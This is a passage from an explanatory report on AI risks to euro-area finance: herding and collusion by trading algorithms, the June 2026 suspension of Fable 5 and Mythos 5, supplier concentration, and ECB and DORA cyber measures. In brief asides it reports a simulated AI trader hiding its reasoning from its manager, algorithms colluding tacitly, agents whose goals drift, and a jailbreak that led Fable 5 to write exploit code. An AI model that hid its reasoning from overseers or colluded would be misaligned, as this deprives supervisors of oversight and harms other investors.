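The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models followed instructions. In a real market, other traders could profit by correcting the mistake. But the result suggests how someone could attack a market by planting false news where many firms' models would read it, without breaking into any bank.

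Models may also trade differently depending on who else is in the market. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), frontier models that had traded on an asset's underlying value began to follow price trends when they traded with trend-followers. The steadying effect in other simulations may therefore come partly from those simulations having only one kind of trader.

#### A run on a fund

The type of AI also matters. Anand and colleagues compared two types in a simulated run on an investment fund. Each AI investor chose whether to withdraw its money or stay in. If too many investors left, the fund could fail and those who stayed would get nothing. But when the economy was strong enough, the fund could survive even if everyone left, so no investor had a good reason to leave.

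One type used Q-learning, which estimates what each action pays and updates the estimate after every trial. These investors all withdrew their money, even when the economy was strong. Leaving always paid a small amount, while staying sometimes paid nothing. Each time staying paid nothing during training, the algorithm lowered its estimate of what staying was worth. Once an algorithm had learned to leave, it had little chance to discover that staying would have paid more. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which avoided even cold stoves after being burned by a hot one.

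The language models never left when the economy was strong. In the middle range, where staying made sense only if the others stayed, identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Their decisions were hard to predict, but they didn't all leave at the same time. Their decisions became more alike when each model got its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. Such information made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

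These results suggest that language models copy one another less than people do but may share mistakes, and that simpler learning algorithms can produce panics for no good reason. They do not support a general claim that AI causes herding. The most worrying results come from deliberately difficult conditions, such as unanimous false news. Real markets are more varied, but they also involve borrowed money, which such simulations mostly leave out.

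### How algorithms could keep prices distorted

Algorithms can also learn to coordinate their trades because doing so earns them more. Suppose a share trades at €100, and only two algorithms have correctly estimated its true value of €110. Every 10,000 shares they buy push the price up by €1, and for simplicity they pay the final price for every share. If each buys 35,000 shares, the price reaches €107 and each makes €3 a share, or €105,000. If each buys only 25,000, the price reaches €105 and each makes €5 a share, or €125,000. Both earn more by buying less, but this leaves the price further from the true value.

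Each could earn more for one round by buying more shares. If one buys 35,000 shares while the other buys 25,000, the price reaches €106 and the first makes €140,000. But if the other then buys 35,000 in every later round, both are back to €105,000 a round. The first gains €15,000 once, then loses €20,000 in every later round. An algorithm that trains on thousands of rounds can learn that buying fewer shares earns the most, although nobody told it to cooperate and it cannot communicate with its rival.

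Dou, Goldstein and Ji found this kind of behaviour in simulations for *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They used reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, the algorithms coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. Dou and colleagues identified two causes. Some algorithms learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, as in the example. Others shared a flaw in how they learned, which made them give up aggressive trading for good after a few unlucky losses. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the mistake made these algorithms richer, whereas in the fund run it made them all worse off.

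Punishment stops working if ordinary trading moves the price too much for an algorithm to detect that its rival has stopped colluding. A third trader who knows the true value and buys freely would also undermine the collusion. Real markets have many such traders, so collusion is probably easier to sustain in an obscure bond than in a large company's shares.

Collusion is less likely than forced selling to cause a financial crisis, because it mainly takes money from other investors. It would become a wider problem if many lenders relied on the distorted price. For example, algorithms might keep a share's price too high by selling it slowly, while banks accept the share as security for loans. If the algorithms then started to compete, the price would drop and the banks would have too little security.

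Regulators could find collusion hard to prove because laws against price-fixing usually require an agreement, and these algorithms collude without one. Adrian warned that agents' strategies may change quickly and be too opaque to monitor during trading. Asking an AI system to explain its trades may not always help, since the simulated trader in Lagarde's speech hid its reasoning from its manager.

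### The flash crash of May 2010

The best-known case of automated selling happened long before AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Ross and colleagues note that nearly $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared.

According to an investigation by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traders were already nervous that day when an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program was designed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

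High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If the fast traders doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 18,000, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

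As prices fell, many other automated systems stopped trading to protect their owners, which removed buyers when sellers needed them. A few shares traded for a single cent. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

No bank failed and no financial crisis followed. Prices recovered before most lenders had demanded cash from investors who had bought with borrowed money, and before most savers had noticed. A similar fall lasting several days could have triggered loss limits and withdrawals that forced investors to sell. The danger of a sudden fall therefore depends largely on whether buyers return before those forced sales begin.

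AI could make that less likely in some markets. Adrian expects AI to speed up the writing and testing of trading strategies, and he warned that fast automated trading could spread from shares and currencies to assets that change hands less often. Firms trade many of these assets privately, with no central exchange that can halt all trading at once. The 2010 program also followed a simple rule that investigators could read afterwards, whereas an AI agent that chooses its own strategy might not leave one.

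Automated trading has improved markets on most days, though. In *Technology as a new frontier for macroprudential policy*, Lagarde (2024) cited research that found it makes shares of large companies easier to buy and sell, because prices adjust faster to new information. In the same speech, she warned that widespread use of AI could increase herding. These effects are compatible because a trader that earns small profits by always offering to buy is useful in normal times, but other investors may come to rely on it and it may stop buying in a panic.

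### What regulators have found

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, warned in a 2024 report that widespread use of AI could lead firms to use similar models and methods, making markets move together more. The ECB warned the same year that prices could become systematically distorted if many institutions relied on a few AI providers to choose their investments, according to Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*. The ESRB's scientific advisers have since given a similar warning. In June 2026 the FSB began a consultation on how firms should adopt AI responsibly.

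*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June about correlated decisions and herding by AI trading agents.

Breeden, of the Bank of England, thought AI agents could worsen price swings in a crisis if they reacted similarly to the same events, especially if their goals had drifted from what their owners intended. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the BIS on Project Logos, a simulated market, to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. The research is at an early stage, and Breeden did not say that herding by AI agents had already moved a real market.

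She suggested two protections. One is a market-wide switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse, much like the five-second halt in 2010. A halt delays selling without adding buyers, and investors who fear one is coming may rush to sell first. The other is to build public goals into the agents so that they avoid worsening a crisis. This is harder because a fund that keeps its shares while everyone else sells will lose money, so firms would have little reason to accept such a goal unless regulators imposed it on all of them.

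Breeden also doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent takes. Central banks may also be too slow to respond if a crisis unfolds in minutes. A February 2025 column on the website Naked Capitalism proposed that the authorities set up automatic emergency lending. Such lending could keep sound funds from having to sell, but it would also go to unsound funds unless someone had checked them beforehand.

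Ross and colleagues want regulators to test models together as well as one at a time. A supervisor who visited each of the ten funds with a limit of €95 would find a sensible rule for limiting losses. The supervisor would have to compare the rules to see that all ten funds would sell at the same price.

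## Dependence on a few foreign AI companies

Banks that buy AI from the same company can all lose it on the same day. Lagarde began with this problem in Venice, but described it for Europe as a whole, which relies on a handful of American suppliers. A bank may lose access because the service breaks down, its price rises too high, or a government orders the supplier to withdraw it.

The harm from a breakdown depends on what a bank uses AI for. If a model summarises contracts, the bank's lawyers can read the contracts themselves for a few days. A model that checks payments for fraud is harder to replace. Suppose it reviews 50,000 suspicious payments a day, and the bank has kept only enough staff to review 5,000. If the model stops, the bank must hold up the other 45,000 or release them unchecked. If ten such banks use the same model, 450,000 payments could be held up within a day, and the people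 and firms waiting for them may run short of cash. The trouble could then spread much as it would after a cyberattack.

Price is a slower danger. Anthropic's Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice as much as the company's older Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. A task that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 would cost 30 cents with Fable 5 and 15 cents with Opus 4.8. For ten million such tasks a year, a bank would pay $3 million instead of $1.5 million. A large bank can easily afford the extra $1.5 million, or avoid it by using the older model.

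An AI supplier can raise prices more easily once a bank has built its software around the supplier's model and would have to retest everything to switch. Even then, higher prices would reduce the bank's profits gradually, giving it time to react. It would have less time if the investment boom collapsed and an AI company that had been selling below cost suddenly had to charge much more or close.

A government order can cut off customers within hours, even if they have paid their bills and broken no rules, as happened five days before Lagarde spoke.

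### The suspension of June 2026

Il Sole 24 Ore's machine-translated *Lagarde says we are deeply vulnerable when it comes to AI* quotes Lagarde as saying that access to the most advanced models had been suspended "for 90 minutes". The suspension lasted 19 days for most customers, from 12 June to 1 July, and was still in force when she spoke. The 90 minutes were probably the notice given to Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), citing Axios, says that American officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw two models or face licensing restrictions. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

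The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted organisations for cyber defence.

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, imposed the restrictions in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. They applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that they covered the company's own foreign employees. The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

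The government and the company described the danger differently. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Anthropic believed the order was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

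Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took its side in an open letter, Freifeld reported, and a person close to the company said the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

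After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the American government early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government testing. European customers got Fable 5 back on terms that Anthropic had worked out with American officials.

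The episode was only a mild test of Europe's banks, because the models had been out for three days and hardly any bank could have come to rely on them for payments or lending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among cybersecurity and technology firms. A similar order against a model that banks had used for two years would do much more harm, especially if it also covered older versions.

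Buying from another American company might not have helped. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Technology analysts at Constellation Research drew a similar lesson for businesses, noting that the government had no set process for approving frontier models, so a company could launch one and then have to withdraw it without warning (Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Alfonso Fuggetta, a computer scientist at the Politecnico di Milano, thought the precedent would outlast the suspension because the United States had shown that it could switch a model off (Fuggetta (2026), in *Why Europe is seriously lagging behind in artificial intelligence*).

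### Europe's long wait for Mythos

The more immediate problem for euro area banks was that they had never had access to Mythos. By mid-May, large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said that euro area banks' lack of access was no excuse for waiting and made it even more important to prepare for attacks using such tools.

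Michael Theurer of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said banks could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find. He warned that companies without the technology might come to depend on help from the state, it-daily reports.

European banks would still get patches for flaws that American banks found in shared software. But American banks aren't searching the software that a European bank wrote for itself, and that bank may be the only one able to repair it.

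EU institutions also had trouble getting access. In the spring, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI wrote to the European Commission offering access to its new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In early June, days before the American order, Anthropic agreed to extend access to Mythos to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, from the Institute for European Policymaking, lists France, Germany, Italy and Spain among them, along with NATO and the EU.

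The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still off. Newsday (2026) reported that the dispute had deepened European distrust of American dominance in AI. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, and that the plan would help G7 members defend themselves against rivals such as China (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

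French President Emmanuel Macron met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on the last day of the G7 summit and planned to push for European access (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). He expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). That same day, as Lagarde was speaking in Venice, the G7 leaders agreed to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

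Nine days later, Lutnick used the phrase "certain trusted partners" in his letter restoring Mythos 5, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). But the partners he approved were American. Euro area banks still had no access on 8 July, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026).

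ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that neither ENISA nor the UK AI Security Institute had received the newer version, 5.1. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6-Astra.

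ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and its access does not let banks search their own systems with the model. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for more orderly access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform would help little if it received the newest models months late, because attackers could find other tools in the meantime.

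### How concentrated the suppliers are

Most large AI models run in the cloud, meaning on computers that customers rent over the internet. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, while European providers had about 15%. These figures cover all customers, so they are only a rough guide to which providers banks use. They also don't measure how important each service is, since a bank might spend 5% of its technology budget on one supplier and be unable to make payments without it.

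Counting suppliers can also make banks look safer than they are. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Four banks that each bought it by a different route would appear to have four suppliers, yet all four would have lost the model on 12 June. Similarly, a bank that buys a fraud checker from one software company and a customer assistant from another could lose both at once if they run on the same model. To find these shared dependencies, supervisors have to ask which model a product uses and where it runs, as well as who sold it. The EU now directly oversees the technology suppliers that it considers critical to finance.

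American companies also depend on Europe. According to figures Lagarde cited in her Bologna lecture in March, the EU makes up one-fifth of the world AI market and Europe provides about a quarter of the leading American technology companies' revenue. The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil* reports her explanation that large markets matter so much to AI developers because their largest training runs cost close to $1 billion each, while running a finished model is relatively cheap. If a developer lost a fifth of its customers, each remaining customer's share of the training cost would rise by a quarter.

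This gives American companies a strong reason to keep serving Europe, but it offers less protection against the American government cutting off access. Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers in June, but the order cut them off. European governments could threaten to restrict American companies in return, though this would be risky while their banks relied on those companies.

### Lagarde's plan for European AI

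Lagarde also wants Europeans to benefit from AI, and she thinks national borders hold European firms back. She made this argument to business leaders at the World Economic Forum's International Business Council in Geneva on 19 August. The EU has about 6% of the world's population but 15% of its researchers, and it produces almost a fifth of the most-cited scientific publications (Lagarde (2026), in *Panel remarks about the European economy*). But companies elsewhere made most of the money from the spread of computers and the internet, and she said Europe must not let this happen again with AI.

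A shortage of capital is part of the problem. According to a 2024 report by the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, young, fast-growing companies in the EU raise about as much as those in San Francisco during their first five years, but by the tenth year they have raised roughly 50% less. About 12% of the EU companies in the report have moved out of the EU, most often to the United States. San Francisco is a demanding comparison, because companies in most of the United States can't raise money as easily either. Investors may also put less into European companies because they expect them to grow less, in which case more capital alone would not close the gap.

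Lagarde argued that the two problems make each other worse. A company that has to deal with different national rules earns less from expanding, so investors have less reason to fund its expansion. She therefore supported "EU Inc.", a proposed optional legal form that would let a company register once and operate under one set of rules across the EU.

She also wants more firms to adopt AI. In a December 2025 survey, euro area firms expected to spend about 9% of their 2026 investment on it. Competition encourages them to spend more. In one study she cited, a firm's expected AI investment rate rose by about 6 percentage points when the share of domestic competitors it believed were investing in AI rose by 10 points. Competitors in other countries had little effect. Lagarde concluded that removing barriers inside the single market would spread the pressure to adopt AI across Europe.

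The faster AI adoption in her plan will make Europe more dependent if its firms buy mostly from American companies, at least until Europe has good suppliers of its own. Adoption may still be worth the risk, because a more productive economy can better afford alternatives. But adoption could speed up within a year or two, while building a new European supplier might take a decade.

The capital market reforms are also slow. In March 2026, EU leaders asked for an agreement by the end of the year on a package to integrate capital markets. The package is part of the Savings and Investment Union, the EU's current name for the capital markets union that Lagarde called for in Venice. In August, legislators still hoped to meet the deadline, but member states remained divided, particularly over whether an EU body should supervise capital markets (Vasques and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Overcome market fragmentation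 or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU*). Countries with large fund industries, such as Luxembourg and Ireland, have been reluctant to give up national supervision. Vasques and Bertuzzi expected the EU to approve EU Inc. by the end of the year.

Fuggetta puts more weight on money than Lagarde does, and calls a lack of capital the real cause of Europe's delay in AI. Large European investors could afford a single $1 billion training run. Competing with the American companies would cost far more, because they pay for many such runs and for the data centres.

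### What other suppliers would cost

Full independence would be expensive. In Bologna, Lagarde cited an estimate that building a complete computer chip supply chain in every major region would cost more than $1 trillion upfront and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. A $30,000 chip would then cost $40,500 to $49,500. Europe would pay only part of the $1 trillion, but its AI companies would have to buy the more expensive chips while competing with American companies that are already ahead.

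European models running on imported chips would be a more modest goal. They might still be weaker or cost more, and a bank that uses a weaker model to search its software will miss flaws that attackers with a better one can find. If all the euro area's banks moved to one European company, an American export order could no longer cut them off from its model, but a single failure at that company could still cut them all off.

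Suppose a bank pays €10 million a year for an American service, and an equally good European one would cost €13 million. If the bank has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing the American service, and the loss would cost it €40 million, its expected loss is €2 million a year. That is less than the €3 million a year it would cost to switch, so the bank stays. But if the disruption would also cost its customers and other banks €60 million, the total expected loss is €5 million a year, and switching would be worthwhile for society. Banks left to themselves may therefore spend too little on protection. A standby contract with a second supplier for €1 million a year would be worthwhile even for the bank alone, if that supplier could take over and was not subject to the same order.

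Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer another form of protection. Constellation Research suggested that businesses might need models they can own. If a bank has a copy on its own computers, the developer cannot switch it off or raise its price. Because the developer cannot withdraw these copies, such models are also hard to control by treaty. In June, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report and write the same code to exploit one of them.

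That result does not show that Kimi is as good as Mythos 5, because the flaws in the report were easy to find. A bank would also need the computers and staff to run an open-weight model, and would have to make sure nobody had hidden harmful behaviour in it. If the developer stopped releasing new versions, the bank's copy would keep working but fall behind. Depending on a Chinese developer for updates might worry European supervisors as much as depending on an American one.

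For many ordinary tasks, though, a bank doesn't need the best model. It could keep an older or open-weight model ready to check payments or answer customers, and regularly practise switching to it. Such a backup would be much less useful for finding new flaws in the bank's software, because a model a few months behind may miss flaws that an attacker's model finds.

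## How the ECB is preparing banks

As the banks' supervisor, the ECB can find out whether they would recover from a cyberattack and push them to prepare for worse ones.

Capital, the usual measure of a bank's strength, is little help in a cyberattack. In *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) gave the example of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. In 2023 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand money, hit its New York branch. The bank had ample funds but could not settle its trades in US government bonds normally. It reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations.

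### The test of 109 banks

The test that Lagarde described in Venice was almost certainly the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, in which banks showed how they would cope with a severe but plausible scenario. Two weeks before Venice, Elderson had given the same number of banks for that test. He also said that banks had since dealt with almost three-quarters of its findings, which fits Lagarde's remark that they had fixed most of the weaknesses. The Next Web called the scenario AI-powered, but Elderson mentioned no later test involving AI.

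The ECB ran its cyber resilience stress test between January and July 2024, almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems, according to The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks' strengths and gaps* (2024). The ECB wanted to know how banks would respond and recover, not whether they could prevent an attack.

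For that purpose, it hardly mattered whether the imaginary attackers used AI, because a bank with damaged account records must make the same repairs either way. AI mainly makes such attacks more likely, and the test did not measure their likelihood.

All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and sent in documents. They had to show that they could activate their crisis plans (Methri, 2024, *ECB Stress Test reveals banks need to strengthen cyber resilience*). The ECB tested 28 of them more thoroughly. Those banks had to actually recover their computer systems and prove that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited them.

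An actual recovery is much better evidence than a written answer. A bank that says it can restore its accounts from a backup in 12 hours may find, when it tries, that the job takes 30 hours or that the backup depends on a system the attack would also have damaged. Supervisors learned mainly whether the other 81 banks had good plans.

The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but that "areas for improvement remain". The first was how banks would keep their business running after an attack, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024). The ECB also told banks to prepare for a wide enough range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets and better understand how much they relied on outside technology companies. It gave each bank its own feedback but did not publish individual results.

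#### What "most weaknesses addressed" means

Lagarde's reassurance relies on a count of findings, which gives small and large problems equal weight. A bank with 20 findings could fix 15 of them, or three-quarters, by updating its emergency plans and contact lists. If one of the other five is that its main account system is too old to restore quickly, the bank may still be unable to recover in time.

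More than a quarter of the findings were still open almost two years after the test. In July 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, told banks to deal with them "without delay".

The ECB's annual review of banks is less reassuring. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported in November that the latest review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. This is compatible with what Lagarde said, because the bank in the example would still count towards the 92% after fixing 15 of its 20 problems, and the review covers more than recovery from an attack. But anyone who heard only that banks had fixed most of their weaknesses would probably have expected better scores.

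The supervisors have rehearsed their own response to a large cyberattack since 2023, Elderson said, including cases in which the attack also damages the computers of the ECB and the national authorities.

### The letter to chief executives

On 3 June, a week after the ECB brought banks together to discuss frontier models, Elderson said that chief executives would get a letter. Lagarde repeated this in Venice. Buch signed the letter, which went out on 7 July, the same day the ESRB published its warning about frontier models. The ESRB had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

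In her letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) gave every significant bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. She wrote that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones. She also called this a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool, so banks could not expect the problem to go away if Anthropic withdrew Mythos.

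The most urgent work is to find and repair flaws faster, starting with systems that attackers can reach from the internet. Banks first need a full list of their software, including suppliers' programs and open-source components. Buch also asked them to hire enough people to patch more often and to require fast repairs in their contracts with suppliers. Because hurried patches can cause outages, she wanted banks to have procedures for making urgent changes safely.

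The longer-term measures start from the assumption that attackers will get in. Buch suggested that banks divide their networks into sections, so that someone who takes over a laptop in a branch cannot reach the payment system. She also suggested that they replace old technology, or add protection if they cannot replace it, and that they rehearse for large numbers of fast attacks, attacks through previously unknown flaws, and the loss of a cloud service. These exercises are closer to the danger from AI than the 2024 exercise, which involved a single damaged database.

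Euro area banks still lacked access to the strongest models when the letter went out, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). Buch, however, encouraged them to consider using other AI tools to find flaws and detect intruders, as long as people supervised them.

In return, the ECB gave the banks' technology staff some relief by postponing its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offering to consider changes to other inspections case by case. Supervisors will get the questionnaire's information five months later, but the delay seems reasonable if the staff who would have filled in the forms are repairing systems instead.

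#### How much force the letter has

In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman called the letter a "material escalation" of what the ECB expects. But Buch relied on duties that banks already had under DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, rather than creating new law, and she listed most of the detailed measures "for consideration". A bank has to produce a plan but largely decides what goes into it. This makes sense because banks run very different systems, but it also means a bank could meet the deadline with a weak plan.

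Much therefore depends on how supervisors use the plans. Each supervisory team will discuss the bank's plan with the bank and monitor progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans, which could reveal problems that no single plan would show. For example, if 30 banks each intend to call the same security company after an attack, the company may not have enough staff to help them all. On 9 November the ECB was still assessing the plans, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), which Buch prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers.

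Most significant banks should be able to pay for the work. Euro area banks were paying out about half of their profits in dividends and share buybacks, according to the same document. A bank that earns €1 billion and pays out half could spend another €50 million on security by cutting the payout by a tenth. Elderson argued that strong profits gave banks an opportunity to invest, but admitted that it would be harder for small and medium-sized banks, whose technology budgets may be too small.

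The letter did not go to smaller banks, although the American payments study found that these banks could leave the largest ones short of cash. The three European Supervisory Authorities, the EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, were working with national authorities on consistent instructions for all financial firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

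### What DORA requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. Before then, rules on technology risk varied by country and sector. Banks must now report serious incidents, test their systems and control the risks from their suppliers.

#### Reporting incidents

A bank must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. For example, a bank that notices an intruder at 8 a.m. on Monday and classifies the incident as major at noon must report by 4 p.m. that day. After the first report, it has 72 hours to send an update, and then a month to send a final report on the cause. A significant bank reports to its national authority, which passes the report to the ECB.

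Fast reports help supervisors connect incidents that look separate. If five banks report trouble with the same program in one afternoon, the authorities can warn other banks before attackers reach them. But the rules allow a bank to take most of a day to decide how serious an incident is, and by the time it reports, an automated attack could have spread to many others.

In 2022, under earlier rules, the ECB fined the Spanish bank Abanca €3.145 million for knowingly missing the deadline to report a 2019 cyberattack.

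The reports are less useful for showing whether AI has made attacks more common. According to Elderson, the number of cyber incidents that banks reported to the ECB rose sharply up to the end of 2024. DORA then changed the reporting thresholds, so fewer cyberattacks qualified, while technical failures with no attacker began to count. The 2025 figures therefore can't be compared with earlier ones, and the change came shortly before AI became much better at hacking.

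#### Controlled attacks

Under DORA, a bank must test the systems behind its most important services at least once a year. Banks that the authorities select for their importance must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally every three years. Specialists study who might attack the bank and how, then try to break into the systems it uses every day. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so the staff who watch for intruders react as they would to a real attack. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and significant banks must hire outside testers.

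These tests check whether attackers can get in and how soon the bank notices, whereas the 2024 stress test assumed the answers. PostTrade 360's *ECB plans a deep dive into banks' counterparty credit risk* quoted Patrick Montagner, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, as saying that the tests were "not entirely new in all countries". DORA made them a legal requirement across the EU.

Three years between full tests is a long time when AI became much better at simulated attacks within months. A bank that passed in January 2026 would have shown it could handle human experts using the tools of that time, and might not face another full test until 2029. Supervisors can ask for more frequent tests, but each one takes months and needs scarce specialists.

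#### Overseeing technology suppliers

DORA also covers banks' technology suppliers. Banks must keep a register of their contracts, secure the right to inspect important suppliers, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical service. A bank that relied on Fable 5 for its fraud checks would have needed such a plan on 12 June, when Anthropic switched the model off.

The three European Supervisory Authorities decide which suppliers are critical to finance as a whole. They consider how many important institutions use a supplier, what for, and how hard it would be to replace. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies:

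| Main business for financial firms | Critical suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Technology services and banking software | Accenture, Capgemini, FIS, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data | Bloomberg, LSEG Data and Risk |

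Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list. The authorities can oversee the cloud services through which many banks use those companies' models, but this gives them little control over the models themselves. Under the criteria, a developer counts as critical only after many banks depend on it. An AI company could become essential to banks before the authorities next update their list.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each critical supplier, and the ECB and national supervisors contribute staff. The lead authority can demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the authority can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or almost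 €500 million over six months.

The authority cannot fine a supplier for rejecting its recommendations, though. It can make the refusal public, and as a last resort supervisors can order the banks to stop using the service. That threat is less convincing when banks have no good alternative, because the order could cause the disruption that the authorities wanted to prevent. And even stricter European oversight would not have allowed an American supplier to ignore the June order from Washington.

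Supervisors check how banks manage their side of these relationships. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) put operational resilience and technology second, after resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks. According to Management Solutions' *Supervisory priorities ECB 2026-2028*, the work includes a series of inspections on cybersecurity, another on outside suppliers, and a study of how well banks would cope if a cloud service failed.

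The European Banking Authority (EBA) found in its autumn 2026 risk report that banks had strong capital and profits. It also warned that cyber threats, fraud and reliance on technology suppliers were becoming more important risks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

### Where the ECB's powers end

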